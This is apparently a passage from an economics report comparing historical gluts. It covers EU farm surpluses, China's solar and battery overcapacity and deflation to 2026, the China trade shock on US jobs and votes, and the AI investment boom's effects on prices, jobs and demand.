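The European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union, began its Common Agricultural Policy in 1962. It taxed imports to keep foreign food expensive and offered to buy unlimited amounts of grain, butter and other products at guaranteed prices. Memories of wartime hunger made this popular, and at first the Community still imported much of its food. But from the early 1970s to the late 1980s, farm output grew by about 2% a year and consumption by only 0.5%.

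By 1986 the Community had well over a million tonnes of butter in storage. It sold some to the Soviet Union at a small fraction of what it had paid, and subsidized exports of other surpluses, which lowered the prices foreign farmers received. Spending on farm markets rose from about 11 billion ECU (the euro's predecessor) in 1980 to over 30 billion in 1991. Consumers also paid for this support through higher food prices. The European Commission, the Community's executive, estimated that 80% of the support went to the largest 20% of farms.

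In 1984 the European Community gave each country a milk quota and imposed a heavy charge on milk above it. This stopped the growth in milk output, but the first quotas were larger than demand, so butter stocks kept growing until governments cut the quotas. Quotas kept milk prices up without unlimited government purchases. They also became valuable property, and a young farmer often had to buy or rent a quota before selling any milk.

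Cutting prices had been politically difficult. In 1971 about 100,000 farmers had protested in Brussels against smaller price increases and a plan to move millions of people out of farming. The 1992 reform, named after the farm commissioner Ray MacSharry, reduced the guaranteed grain price by about 30% over three years but compensated farmers for the loss.

Suppose the price falls from 150 to 105 ECU a tonne, and the average yield in a region is 5 tonnes per hectare. Each farmer there receives a payment of 45 × 5 = 225 ECU per hectare, whatever his own yield. A farmer with an average yield loses nothing, but an extra tonne now earns him 105 ECU instead of 150, so he has less reason to buy more fertilizer. Larger growers also had to leave 15% of their land idle to receive the payments.

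Government grain stocks fell from more than 30 million tonnes in 1993 to a few million three years later. High world prices helped, and European livestock farmers bought more local grain because it was cheaper. The reform did not save taxpayers money, since they now paid for support that shoppers had previously financed through higher prices. Large farms still received the most, because the payments depended on how much land they had.

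## Excess capacity and falling prices in China since 2022

China's worst surpluses since 2022 have been in solar panels, batteries and cars. Its factory prices fell for 41 months in a row, even though it has a modern central bank and a currency that is not tied to gold. Prices began to rise in March 2026, mainly because energy and metals became more expensive.

### How long prices fell

Producer prices, the prices factories charge for their goods, were lower than a year earlier in every month from October 2022 to February 2026. The steepest fall was 5.4%, in June 2023, and FXStreet (2025) reported a fall of 3.6% in June 2025. Over the full year, producer prices fell by 3.0% in 2023, 2.2% in 2024 and, according to the National Bureau of Statistics' *Industrial Producer Price Indexes in December 2025*, 2.6% in 2025. The total fall over the three years was about 7.6%, roughly the pace at which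 American and British wholesale prices fell between 1873 and 1896. Consumer prices hardly moved. The Bank of Finland's research institute, BOFIT, put consumer price inflation for 2025 at about zero in *Price pressures remain subdued in China* (2026).

The broadest measure is the GDP deflator, the average price of everything a country produces. Caixin Global (2026) reported that it fell for 12 quarters in a row before rising in the second quarter of 2026. Yu (2026), in *China’s Third-Quarter GDP Growth Edges Up to 4.5%*, shows that the rise continued:

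| Change from a year earlier | Apr–Jun 2025 | Jan–Mar 2026 | Apr–Jun 2026 | Jul–Sep 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending in yuan | 3.9% | 4.9% | 5.9% | 6.0% |
| Output, adjusted for prices | 5.2% | 5.0% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Prices across the economy | −1.2% | −0.1% | +1.6% | +1.4% |

Total spending kept growing throughout, unlike in the early 1930s, but slowly by Chinese standards. The 3.9% growth rate in spring 2025 was the lowest since the quarterly data began in 1993, apart from the pandemic (The Japan Times, 2025).

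In October 2026, the latest month with official data, producer prices were 5.7% higher than a year earlier. The National Bureau of Statistics reported that mining prices rose 27.9% and raw materials 11.6%, while factories charged 0.1% less for consumer goods. Manufacturers paid 7.9% more for fuel and materials, so many were worse off than when prices were falling.

Consumer prices rose by 0.7%. Gasoline contributed 0.63 percentage points of this, and phones, computers and storage devices contributed another 0.26 because the AI boom had made electronics scarce, according to Xinhua's *Economic Watch* (2026). All other prices together therefore lowered the index slightly. Raymond Yeung, an economist at the bank ANZ, told The Edge Singapore in July that the rise was "bad inflation", driven by costs. Deflation has ended by the usual measures, but much of the weak demand and excess capacity that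 caused it remains.

### The glut of solar panels

In 2020 China promised to reach net-zero carbon emissions by 2060. Local governments then offered solar firms land, tax breaks and finance, according to *China's Solar Industry Is in Upheaval*, from the Washington research institute CSIS. By 2024 the world's factories, most of them in China, could make more than twice as many panels as people installed.

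Solar panel prices halved in 2023 and fell by another quarter in 2024. The price of polysilicon, the purified silicon in most panels, fell from 230,000 yuan a ton to 65,000 in 2023 and by a further 40% in 2024. By July 2026 some panels cost less than 0.70 yuan per watt, or about 10 US cents, as Kim (2026) reported in South Korea's *Electronic Times*.

Lower prices attracted buyers. The world installed roughly 240 gigawatts (GW) of solar panels in 2022. It installed a record 664 GW in 2025 (Kizhakedath 2026, *Global Solar Market Hits Record 664 GW in 2025*). But selling 2.8 times as many panels at 38% of the old price brings in little more revenue. This implies a price elasticity of about 1, though subsidies and climate policy also raised sales. Meanwhile, manufacturers had built hundreds of gigawatts of new capacity.

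Six of the largest Chinese solar companies together lost about 25 billion yuan ($3.7 billion) in the first nine months of 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese PV Firms Show Signs of Improvement* (2026). Their loss shrank from about 8 billion yuan in the second quarter to about 7 billion in the third. Five of the six had debts worth more than 75% of their assets.

The five biggest firms had already cut their workforce by over 30% in 2024. These losses were too small to show in the national figures, and the official urban unemployment rate has stayed at about 5.2%. That rate may miss migrant workers who go back to their villages. Among people aged 16 to 24 who were not students, unemployment reached almost 19% in August 2025.

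In 2026 demand for panels fell as well. New solar farms used to receive a fixed price for their electricity, but since June 2025 they have had to compete in auctions. This change reduced demand for panels while the government was trying to end the glut. Chinese installations in the first nine months of 2026 were almost 55% lower than a year earlier, according to Kizhakedath's *China Renewable Energy Market Forecast Cut by 13 Percent* (2026). Some of that drop reflects a rush to build before the rules changed. The research firm BloombergNEF expects China to install 243 GW in all of 2026, down from 383 GW, according to Joule Post's *Global Solar Forecast 2026 Cut to 556 GW as China Growth Craters* (2026).

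### Why capacity outgrew sales

Local officials had good reason to want new factories, which brought jobs, tax revenue and a better chance of promotion, while the harm from extra output fell mostly on firms in other provinces.

Credit was easy to get. After property developers began to default in 2021, banks looked for other borrowers, and their medium- and long-term loans to manufacturers grew by about 30% in 2023. A loan to build a factory adds to demand during construction and then to supply for many years. This may help explain why easier credit failed to raise prices, a puzzle that Chang and Xiong's *Why China’s Monetary Expansion Has Not Brought Back Inflation* discusses.

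Firms that were losing money often kept producing. Suppose a panel costs 0.65 yuan per watt in materials, power and wages, and another 0.15 yuan in interest and equipment. At a price of 0.70 yuan, the firm loses 0.10 yuan per watt. If it closes the factory, it loses 0.15 yuan, because it still bears the interest and equipment costs, so it keeps producing. TCL Zhonghuan, one of the six companies, said in its third-quarter report that prices were hovering around "cash costs", as we would expect if firms keep producing until prices fall below those costs. Local governments and banks also keep weak firms in business, because closures would eliminate jobs and expose bad loans.

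More than 40 smaller solar firms have gone bankrupt, been sold or left the industry. But TaiyangNews' *PV Market Faces Lower Demand And Persistent Overcapacity* (2026) reports that mergers have barely changed capacity and that polysilicon plants can still make about three times what the market needs.

Technology also improved quickly. CSIS reports that typical mass-produced solar cells converted 21.8% of sunlight into electricity in 2018 and 25.4% in 2024, so a cell of the same size now produces about 17% more power. A newer type of cell grew from 8% to 70% of the market in three years. Firms had to buy new equipment to stay in business, like the farmers on Cochrane's treadmill. In batteries, the IEA's *Strengthening supply chains can improve resilience and reduce economic security risks* attributes over 40% of China's cost advantage over Europe to more efficient and automated factories.

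BloombergNEF estimated in late 2024 that the world could make over two and a half times as many battery cells as it was buying. This glut may be shorter than the solar glut because demand for batteries is growing faster. Chinese output of lithium-ion batteries rose 39.5% in the first nine months of 2026, according to Xinhua's *China's GDP expands 4.5 pct year on year in Q3* (2026).

Chinese car plants used about 72% of their capacity in 2024. In May 2025 BYD, the largest maker of electric cars, cut some of its prices by up to 34%. CaixaBank Research found that car prices had been falling by around 5% a year for two years, compared with a long-run average of 2%. It pointed to higher productivity, fierce competition and slower growth in demand, but did not try to estimate how much each contributed.

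### Overproduction, property or poor households

Cheap panels and cars don't explain why prices fell across the economy, because buyers could have spent the savings on other things.

One explanation for the weak spending is the collapse in property. The government restricted developers' borrowing in 2020, and Evergrande, one of the largest developers, defaulted in 2021. By 2024, the floor area of new homes sold was little more than half its 2021 level. Builders bought less steel and cement, and families whose savings were mostly in housing felt poorer. *How China's Economy Can Pivot to Consumption-led Growth* (Garcia-Macia, 2026), written for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), argues that the property slump and a weak social safety net have made consumers less willing to spend.

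Another explanation is that Chinese households receive too little of the national income and save too much of what they receive. Their consumption is only about 40% of national output, well below the share in most rich countries, and they save about a third of their disposable income. But consumption's share of output was just as low around 2010, when prices were rising, so low consumption doesn't explain why deflation began when it did, though it helps explain why consumer spending didn't make up for the lost spending on housing.

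The property slump fits the timing better, since it began about a year before producer prices started to fall. (Some of the first declines also came from raw materials, which had been unusually expensive in 2021.) But weak demand alone should have led factories to cut output, and industrial output grew by 5.3% in the first nine months of 2026, while retail sales of goods rose by only 1.1%.

Total spending grew by about 7% in 2019. If it had grown that fast in the spring of 2025, the same output could have sold at prices almost 2% higher than a year earlier, instead of 1.2% lower. This suggests that slow growth in spending was the main reason for the general fall in prices. Excess capacity better explains why prices fell furthest in industries such as solar. Slow spending growth and excess capacity also have a common source in the shift of lending from apartments to factories.

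*The strength of the inflation-output link in China* (Juselius and Li, 2026) found that Chinese inflation depends on expected inflation and on the output gap, the difference between what an economy produces and what it can comfortably produce. This confirms that idle capacity holds prices down, but it doesn't show whether capacity is idle because firms built too many factories or because customers stopped buying.

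Comparing places and industries could provide better evidence. If overbuilding were the main cause, prices should have fallen most where capacity grew fastest, while output there kept rising. If the main cause were the property slump, shops should have done worst in the cities where home prices fell furthest. If it were low household income, cash payments to households should raise spending and prices more than the same amount in loans to firms. China has not yet tried such payments on a large scale.

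In October 2026, manufacturers paid 1.9% less than a year earlier for building materials and 1.1% less for iron and steel, while most other materials had become much more expensive. A property slump would have this effect, but the steel industry also has too many mills. Official figures may overstate output growth. BOFIT (2026) estimated growth of 3.1% for the second quarter of 2026, compared with the official 4.3%. If growth has been overstated, China has had less deflation but a weaker economy than the official figures show.

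### The campaign against "involution"

Chinese officials use the word "involution" for competition in which firms work ever harder and nobody gains. Party leaders began to warn against it in 2024. In July 2025 President Xi Jinping chaired a meeting that called for closing outdated capacity and ending disorderly price cutting. Voters could not put pressure on the government, but strikes and protests over unpaid wages had become more common, and local governments were losing tax revenue.

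Polysilicon producers planned a fund to buy and close about a third of the industry's capacity, a plan similar to the American program that paid farmers to leave land idle. The fund started in December 2025 with 3 billion yuan, about an eighth of what the six solar companies lost in the first nine months of 2026. The industry ministry also inspected the energy use of 41 polysilicon companies so it could press the least efficient to improve or close.

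Other measures dealt with prices. A law that took effect in October 2025 banned online platforms from forcing merchants to sell below cost. In August 2026, eight polysilicon producers promised not to sell below a cost set by an industry accounting standard (Zhang, *Eight major polysilicon producers in China pledge to avoid below-cost sales*, 2026). The government followed in September with new standards for energy use and cost accounting (Caixin Global, *China Moves to Rein In Solar Price War as Oversupply Batters Industry*, 2026).

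Price floors of this kind are hard to design. If the official cost is based on the most efficient plant, most firms can keep losing money. If it is based on an average plant, efficient firms have to charge more than they need to, and inefficient ones survive. Each firm also gains by quietly undercutting the others. *Chinese polysilicon producers weigh price floor, output cuts amid oversupply* (2026) reports that by October 11 eight producers were meeting privately to discuss below-cost sales and output cuts.

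To raise demand, the government paid people to replace old cars and appliances, setting aside about 150 billion yuan in 2024 and 300 billion in 2025. Sales of these goods jumped at first, but a family that buys a refrigerator in 2025 does not need another in 2026. Total retail sales fell in May 2026 and grew by only 1% in June. The IMF, in *People's Republic of China* (2026), called the government's measures modest for the size of the problem.

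An official statistician quoted by gov.cn gave the campaign some of the credit for firmer prices in late 2025. A commentary in Caixin Global (2026) credited both the campaign and a slowdown in manufacturing investment. Chinese investment in clean-technology factories fell from $189 billion in 2023 to $60 billion in 2025, according to the Clean Investment Monitor. This fall began before the campaign, so firms were probably responding mostly to their own losses.

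The rise in producer prices is weak evidence that the campaign is working. Zhang Chenxu (2026) reported that when the index turned positive in March 2026, prices in the mining of metals such as copper had risen by 36.4%. In October, six energy-related industries accounted for more than 80% of the monthly rise, according to Xinhua's *China's PPI continues monthly rise on higher energy prices* (2026). Car prices held steady that month after falling for three months. SMM's *Costs Rise, Buyers Resist* (2026) found that export prices for a standard type of solar panel recovered a little in August and September but were still below their early July level. The campaign may have slowed the price wars so far, but it has not removed the excess capacity that causes them.

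### Cheap exports and foreign tariffs

China exported much of what its households did not buy, and its trade surplus reached about $1.2 trillion in 2025. Buyers in poorer countries benefited. In Pakistan, for example, families and businesses put large numbers of cheap Chinese solar panels on their roofs. Rival manufacturers lost out, including the Swiss solar firm Meyer Burger, which closed its main German factory in 2024 and filed for bankruptcy in 2025.

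The United States charges a 50% tariff on Chinese solar cells and has charged 100% on Chinese electric cars since 2024. The European Union added duties of up to 35.3% on Chinese electric cars, on top of its normal 10%. Joule Post reports that solar panel prices in the United States rose by 35.1% in the three months before further import measures due on December 4, 2026, while European prices were falling. The barriers have encouraged companies to build panel factories in the United States, but these factories still import most of their cells. Chinese firms have sold more to Asia and the Middle East instead.

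### How earlier Chinese imports changed American jobs and votes

American hostility to Chinese goods began with an earlier wave of imports in the 1990s and 2000s. Chinese factories sold Americans far more furniture, clothing, toys and electronics, especially after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001.

The economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson measured the effects in *The China Syndrome* (2013) by comparing 722 local areas. They first calculated how exposed each area was:

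exposure = sum over industries of (area's share of US jobs in the industry × growth in Chinese imports) ÷ number of workers in the area

For example, suppose an area has 50,000 workers in all and 2% of America's furniture jobs, and imports of Chinese furniture grow by $5 billion. Its exposure is 0.02 × $5 billion ÷ 50,000 = $2,000 per worker. Imports might also grow because Americans want more furniture, and that demand would help local factories. To exclude the effect of demand, the researchers used only the part of the growth that matched rising Chinese sales to eight other rich countries.

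Each extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker over a decade reduced the share of working-age people with manufacturing jobs by about 0.6 percentage points, or 1.2 points in the example. Chinese imports explained about a quarter of the fall in American manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007. The same $1,000 lowered yearly household earnings by about $550 per working-age adult, while government benefits rose by only about $58 per person. A later study with Daron Acemoglu and Brendan Price estimated total job losses of 2.0 to 2.4 million between 1999 and 2011.

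Comparisons between areas show which ones lost more, but are less reliable for estimating the total national loss. They leave out gains shared nationwide, such as cheaper goods, and other economists have found that growing exports created many jobs over the same period. There is stronger evidence that the losses were concentrated and lasting. In exposed areas, the share of adults with jobs was still lower in 2019, almost a decade after the growth in Chinese imports had leveled off.

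*Places versus People* (2025), by Autor, Dorn, Hanson and two colleagues, tracks individual workers. Employment in exposed areas had more than recovered by 2019, but mostly in lower-paid services such as retail and health care. Young people and immigrants took most of these jobs. Few former factory workers moved into them, and few left the area, so the areas recovered much better than the workers who had lost their jobs.

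The same three economists, working with Kaveh Majlesi, found that exposed areas also moved toward Republican candidates for president between 2000 and 2016. In elections to Congress, exposed districts with a white majority became more likely to elect conservative Republicans, while other exposed districts became more likely to elect liberal Democrats. The economists calculated that if Chinese imports had grown half as fast, Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania in 2016, and therefore the presidency. Because Donald Trump won each of these states by less than one percentage point, many other influences could also have changed the result.

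Trump put tariffs on many Chinese goods in 2018 and 2019. Autor, Dorn, Hanson and Anne Beck found in 2024 that the tariffs did not raise employment in the industries they protected, and that China's retaliation eliminated jobs, mainly in farming. Residents of areas with more protected industries nevertheless became more likely to vote for Trump in 2020.

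## What AI has done so far to prices, jobs and spending

AI has so far added more to demand in the United States than to supply, and it has raised some prices without clearly lowering many others. In 2026, when Chinese solar firms could not find enough buyers for their panels, memory chip suppliers could not keep up with demand from AI companies.

### Cheaper AI and more expensive electronics

AI itself is quickly getting cheaper. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), cites an estimate that better algorithms make models three times more efficient each year. At that rate, a task that costs $9 to compute today would cost $1 in two years, even if chips did not improve. Customers may still spend more, because they use more AI and switch to stronger models.

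Few of these savings have lowered the prices people pay for other things. Software prices have risen, which Carollo and colleagues think may partly reflect new AI features. The clearest sign of falling prices comes from freelance work. Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou studied freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. They found that those who sold writing and editing got about 2% fewer jobs a month and earned about 5% less, which suggests pay per job fell by about 3%.

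Memory chips, which phones and laptops need as well as AI, have become much more expensive. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's research blog, reported in May that demand from AI had pushed up prices for two years and that the higher cost was reaching consumer electronics. The market research firm IDC expects the average smartphone to cost about 29% more in 2026 and the number sold to fall by about 14%, according to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026). Buyers would then spend about 11% more in total on fewer phones, as happens in a shortage.

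The evidence on electricity is mixed. Data centers, the buildings full of computers that run AI and other online services, raise bills mainly where power is already scarce. PJM, which runs the power market for all or part of 13 eastern states and Washington, D.C., pays power plants to be available when needed. Its independent monitor attributed about $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion cost of these payments for 2025–26 to data centers. But researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that between 2019 and 2024, electricity prices tended to rise less in states where demand grew faster, because more customers shared the fixed cost of the grid.

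US consumer prices rose by about 3.7% over the year to late 2026. Carollo and colleagues found that AI's effects on chip and software prices were large enough to raise overall inflation. The effect is probably modest because households spend only a small part of their budgets on these products. If electronics were 2% of spending and their prices rose by 15%, they would add 0.3 percentage points to inflation.

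### Jobs, pay and total spending

American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. Unemployment still fell to 4.0% because the labor force shrank by 178,000 (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). Job growth averaged only 71,000 a month in 2026. But the economist Dean Baker, quoted in Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), said that even the previous three months' average of 47,000 was enough to keep unemployment from rising, because net immigration was close to zero.

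Slow hiring is weak evidence that AI is replacing workers. The unemployment rate would not count people who had given up looking for work because of AI. Their leaving would shrink the labor force, but so do an aging population and low immigration. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, said in November that there had been "relatively little displacement" so far, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026).

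Workers' share of output has fallen further than one would expect from employment figures. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published on December 8, reports that the labor share outside farming was 52.7% of business output in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. By a broader Commerce Department measure, workers' pay and benefits were 49.6% of national income, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026).

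Most of the decline in U.S. workers' share of national income came before AI was in wide use. The share was 66.2% in late 1960 and mostly between 54% and 57% after 2010, as Phillips (2026) showed in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*. AI may have contributed to the latest fall by raising technology companies' profits, but the national figures cannot separate this effect from other causes.

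Whether workers are worse off depends on the measure. Average hourly wages rose by 3% in the year to November, less than prices did. Hourly compensation, which includes benefits and bonuses, rose by 0.7% more than prices in the year to the third quarter. High earners' bonuses can raise this average even if a typical worker gains nothing.

Output and prices are both rising, so total spending has not collapsed. By Imas's formula, the fall in the labor share from 56% to 52.7% would have cut output by about 5%, but investment and spending by shareholders seem to have more than offset that effect so far.

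### Young workers in exposed occupations

National averages could hide losses in particular jobs. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a Stanford study that Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen published in August 2025, used payroll records of millions of American workers. It found that since late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed jobs. Older workers in the same occupations had no similar decline.

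The Stanford researchers compared workers within the same firm, so a bad year for the whole firm would not explain the result. Their method is less able to rule out problems that affected only junior staff. For example, technology companies hired heavily in 2021 and cut back when interest rates rose in 2022, which may have hurt beginners the most.

Stanford updated the study in August 2026. Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, cited the update in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (Furman, 2026), where he wrote of difficult issues in "certain pockets of the labor market". He also estimated that AI could do 95% of the work he did as a junior member of the council's staff in the 1990s. This is a judgment about what AI can do, and employers may take years to use it for such work.

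Other research has found little effect. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records of pay and hours. They found that chatbots had no measurable effect on either in 2023 and 2024, and they ruled out average effects larger than 1%. AI has improved a lot since then. Carollo and colleagues, who completed most of their analysis in June 2026, saw some effect on early-career workers and in a few narrow occupations, and expected most of the change to come later.

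These findings are compatible. If young people in highly exposed jobs are 2% of all workers, a 13% fall in their employment removes about 0.25% of all jobs. That loss is serious for recent graduates but too small to reduce national spending much.

### Whether AI has raised productivity

American output per hour grew at a yearly rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026. The first estimate, a month earlier, was 3.6% (Newsroom America, *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026*, 2026), so a single quarter's figure is weak evidence. Since the end of 2019, productivity has grown by 2.3% a year, faster than the 1.5% of the previous twelve years but close to the average since 1947.

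Carollo and colleagues attribute the recent improvement mostly to causes that came before generative AI. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consulting firm EY-Parthenon, agrees in Roytburg's *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* (2026). But Imas wrote in the March 2026 update of *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that revised national data were starting to show gains from AI. Both views could be right, since AI may have recently added to an improvement that began for other reasons.

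Surveys differ widely on how many firms use AI. The Census Bureau put the share at about 18% at the end of 2025, according to Jeffrey Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026). American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* describes a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries that put it at 69%. The Census survey includes many very small firms, which probably explains much of the gap.

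Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues surveyed American executives for *AI, Productivity, and Work* (2026) and found that most firms' use of AI was still shallow. The executives believed that AI had raised productivity by more than their firms' figures showed. The gains came mainly from innovation and higher demand rather than cost cutting. If this continues, it is good for employment, because the spiral in the CitriniResearch memo starts with firms using AI to cut their payrolls.

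### Why the building boom added demand first

Like China's new factories, a data center adds to demand while its owner is paying builders and equipment makers, and it adds to supply only once it opens. By then the builders need other work, so total construction spending stays up only if companies start new projects.

The boom is already larger than the telecom boom of the late 1990s, which peaked at about 1.5% of GDP. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, added up investment by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle:

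| | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment, $ billion | 155 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 1,090 |
| Compared with US GDP | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 3.4% |

(The figures include the companies' investment abroad and some that has nothing to do with AI.)

The effect on American output has been much smaller than these sums suggest. In *The AI Boom’s Two Engines* (2026), Furman used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate what would have happened without the boom. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centers and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend. He assumed that 75% of this went on imports, which create jobs and income in countries such as Taiwan. That leaves

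1.3% × 0.25 ≈ 0.3%

of GDP in extra demand for American products, and his full simulation also shows GDP about 0.3% higher.

The stock market boom contributed about as much again, because people whose shares have risen spend more. Together, the two raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. Some other investment shrank. Spending on factory construction fell by 22% in a year, and office and warehouse construction each fell by 13%. Higher interest rates may have contributed to these declines, since the AI boom added demand to an economy already near full employment.

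Other estimates of AI's role are higher. Wray's *Minsky’s Vision and the Coming AI-Induced Crash* attributes 40% of American growth in the first half of 2025 to spending on AI. Such figures can mislead if they count imported chips as American output. Furman's estimate treats imports correctly, but it depends on one model and leaves out any productivity gains.

Companies are also borrowing more to build. The same five firms will probably invest more than the cash their operations generate for the first time in 2026, according to Van Nieuwerburgh's *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026). They increasingly rely on leases, joint ventures and private loans, which make it harder to see who would bear the losses if demand for AI fell short of expectations.

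### What would justify the investment

The Wachters asked how productive AI must become for all this spending to pay off. In their model, a firm invests until the last dollar just covers the return investors require plus wear and obsolescence. The amount of capital worth having is then

*K* = *z* × [α/(*r* + δ)]^(1/(1 − α))

where *z* is productivity in the AI sector, α the share of its output that goes to capital, *r* the required return and δ the share of capital that wears out each year. If *r*, δ and α stay the same, *K* rises in proportion to *z*. To explain the investment expected through 2027, productivity in the AI sector has to rise about 2.7-fold. This alone would add about 5 percentage points to total economic growth by 2030, and further advances would add more.

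The calculation shows what companies must believe if they are investing sensibly, but it isn't evidence that they are right. Telecom companies in the 1990s also invested as if they expected enormous growth in sales, and many went bankrupt. Companies may also overspend because they fear a rival will dominate the market.

Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble*, argues that investors' mistakes could leave the economy permanently richer. AI moves income to owners of capital, who save more as they get wealthier and so accept lower returns. In the long run, the return they require is

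*R* = ρ/(1 + θ*W*)

where *W* is their wealth, ρ is the return they would require without any special wish to be wealthy, and θ measures that wish. If ρ is 5%, they require 4% when θ*W* is 0.25 but only 2.5% when it is 1. Suppose data centers earn 3% after wear. Investors in the first situation would not build them, but investors in the second would.

A period of excessive optimism can take the economy from the first situation to the second. Investors who expect more than 3% build data centers and accumulate wealth. If they realize their mistake when θ*W* has reached 1, share prices fall but the data centers are still worth keeping. If they realize it at 0.5, when they require 3.3%, investment shrinks and the economy returns to the first situation. When the transition succeeds, wages are higher because workers have more equipment, but labor's share of income is smaller.

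The model shows how a boom can be useful even if it is a financial mistake. It is little help in judging the danger of a glut, because it assumes interest rates adjust until saving equals investment and every worker has a job. The boom's benefit lasts only if owners keep replacing chips as they wear out or become obsolete.

### The fall in AI shares and the telecom crash

AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. On November 5 the Nasdaq Composite, which includes many technology companies, fell 5.5% to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). An index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November, as 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026).

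In Furman's simulation, an end to both the data center boom and the gains in AI shares would reduce growth by about half a percentage point in the next year and a quarter point the year after, enough to slow the economy but not to cause a recession. But in the Fed's model, a bust is roughly a boom in reverse, so the simulation would understate the damage if losses on data centers caused lenders to fail.

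The telecom boom is the closest recent comparison. After Congress opened telephone markets to more competition in 1996, companies borrowed heavily to lay fiber-optic cable. Some in the industry said internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing more than twelvefold a year, but the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko found that it was only about doubling each year. New equipment also let each fiber carry far more data, so the networks' capacity grew faster than the amount of cable.

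In 2001 and 2002, companies were using less than 5% of the fiber they had laid, according to estimates at the time. The price of sending data over long distances fell by more than 90% within a few years. Global Crossing and WorldCom, two of the largest network owners, went bankrupt in 2002, and the industry cut about half a million jobs. The Nasdaq lost 78% of its value between March 2000 and October 2002.

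The damage to the whole economy was much smaller. The US had a mild recession in 2001, and unemployment rose from 3.9% at the end of 2000 to 6.3% in June 2003. Consumer prices kept rising. Telecom was a small part of the economy, and the Federal Reserve cut interest rates quickly.

Cheap fiber capacity later helped online video and other services grow. Much of the cable still sat idle for a long time, and Wray writes that only the AI boom put it to work, though video streaming had already used some of it for years. Fiber lasts for decades, so it was still usable when demand grew. AI chips become outdated within a few years, so an AI glut would leave behind buildings and power connections but fewer useful machines. An AI glut might also end sooner, because companies could stop replacing old chips.

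### Power bills, protests and elections

Americans were uneasy about AI before it had much effect on jobs. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 50% said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 10% said they were more excited than concerned.

People have organized mostly against data centers, which Collyns (2026) describes as both a boost to the economy and a source of "heated opposition". Residents object to higher power bills, water use, noise and the loss of farmland. In August 2025, after crowded public meetings, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large data center project. The research group Data Center Watch counted $64 billion of American projects that local opposition had blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025.

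These complaints have also affected elections. In November 2025 Democrats won two seats on the commission that regulates Georgia's electricity prices, after campaigning against higher bills. A year later the party won control of Congress in midterm elections that, according to Reuters, swung partly on a backlash against the rapid AI buildout. It is hard to say how much the backlash mattered, because inflation had troubled voters for about five years and the president's party usually loses seats in midterms. Voters may also have blamed data centers for prices that had risen for other reasons, because data centers are easy to see.

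Governments have mostly encouraged the boom. More than 30 states offer tax breaks for data centers, though some have begun to protect other electricity customers. Since July 2025, Ohio's regulator has required new large data centers served by the utility AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, even if they use less. The rule reduces the risk that households will pay for power lines built for data centers that close or never open. Governments have done much less for people who might lose work to AI. The Federal Reserve has set up a task force to study AI's effects on the economy, and Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Xinhua that the new Democratic majority would probably propose job incentives and more training.

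## What turned some gluts into crises

Total spending collapsed in only one of the six episodes, the Great Depression. In the other five, many producers and workers lost their livelihoods while the rest of the economy kept growing, though with interruptions.

| | British textiles, 1770–1850 | Falling prices, 1873–96 | US farming, 1920–40 | Great Depression, 1929–33 | Farming after 1945 | China since 2022 |
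|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity gain | Hours to spin cotton down 99% by 1795 | Output per head up by a quarter to a third in 23 years | Output per hour up 1.6% a year | Output per factory hour up about 30% in 1923–29 | Output per hour up 5% to 6.5% a year until 1960 | Solar cells 17% more powerful in six years |
| Demand for the product | Elastic at first | Inelastic for grain | Inelastic | Varied by industry | Inelastic | Elasticity about 1 for solar panels |
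| Producers' debt | Probably small for hand weavers | Heavy for many US farmers | Heavy | Heavy for farmers | Low at first | Heavy in solar |
| Monetary regime | Gold, except 1797–1821 | Gold | Gold until 1933 | Gold, until countries left it | Loose link to gold until 1971 | No link to gold |
| Other work | Often badly paid | In cities or abroad | In cities until 1930 | Very scarce | Plentiful for most | Scarce for the young |
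| Political result | Riots, which the army put down | US Populists, European grain tariffs | Farm strikes, payments to grow less | New Deal, Nazi gains in Germany | Lasting subsidies | Tariffs abroad |
| Total spending | Grew, with slumps | Level or rising slowly | Grew until 1929 | Fell 45% in the US | Grew | Grew slowly |

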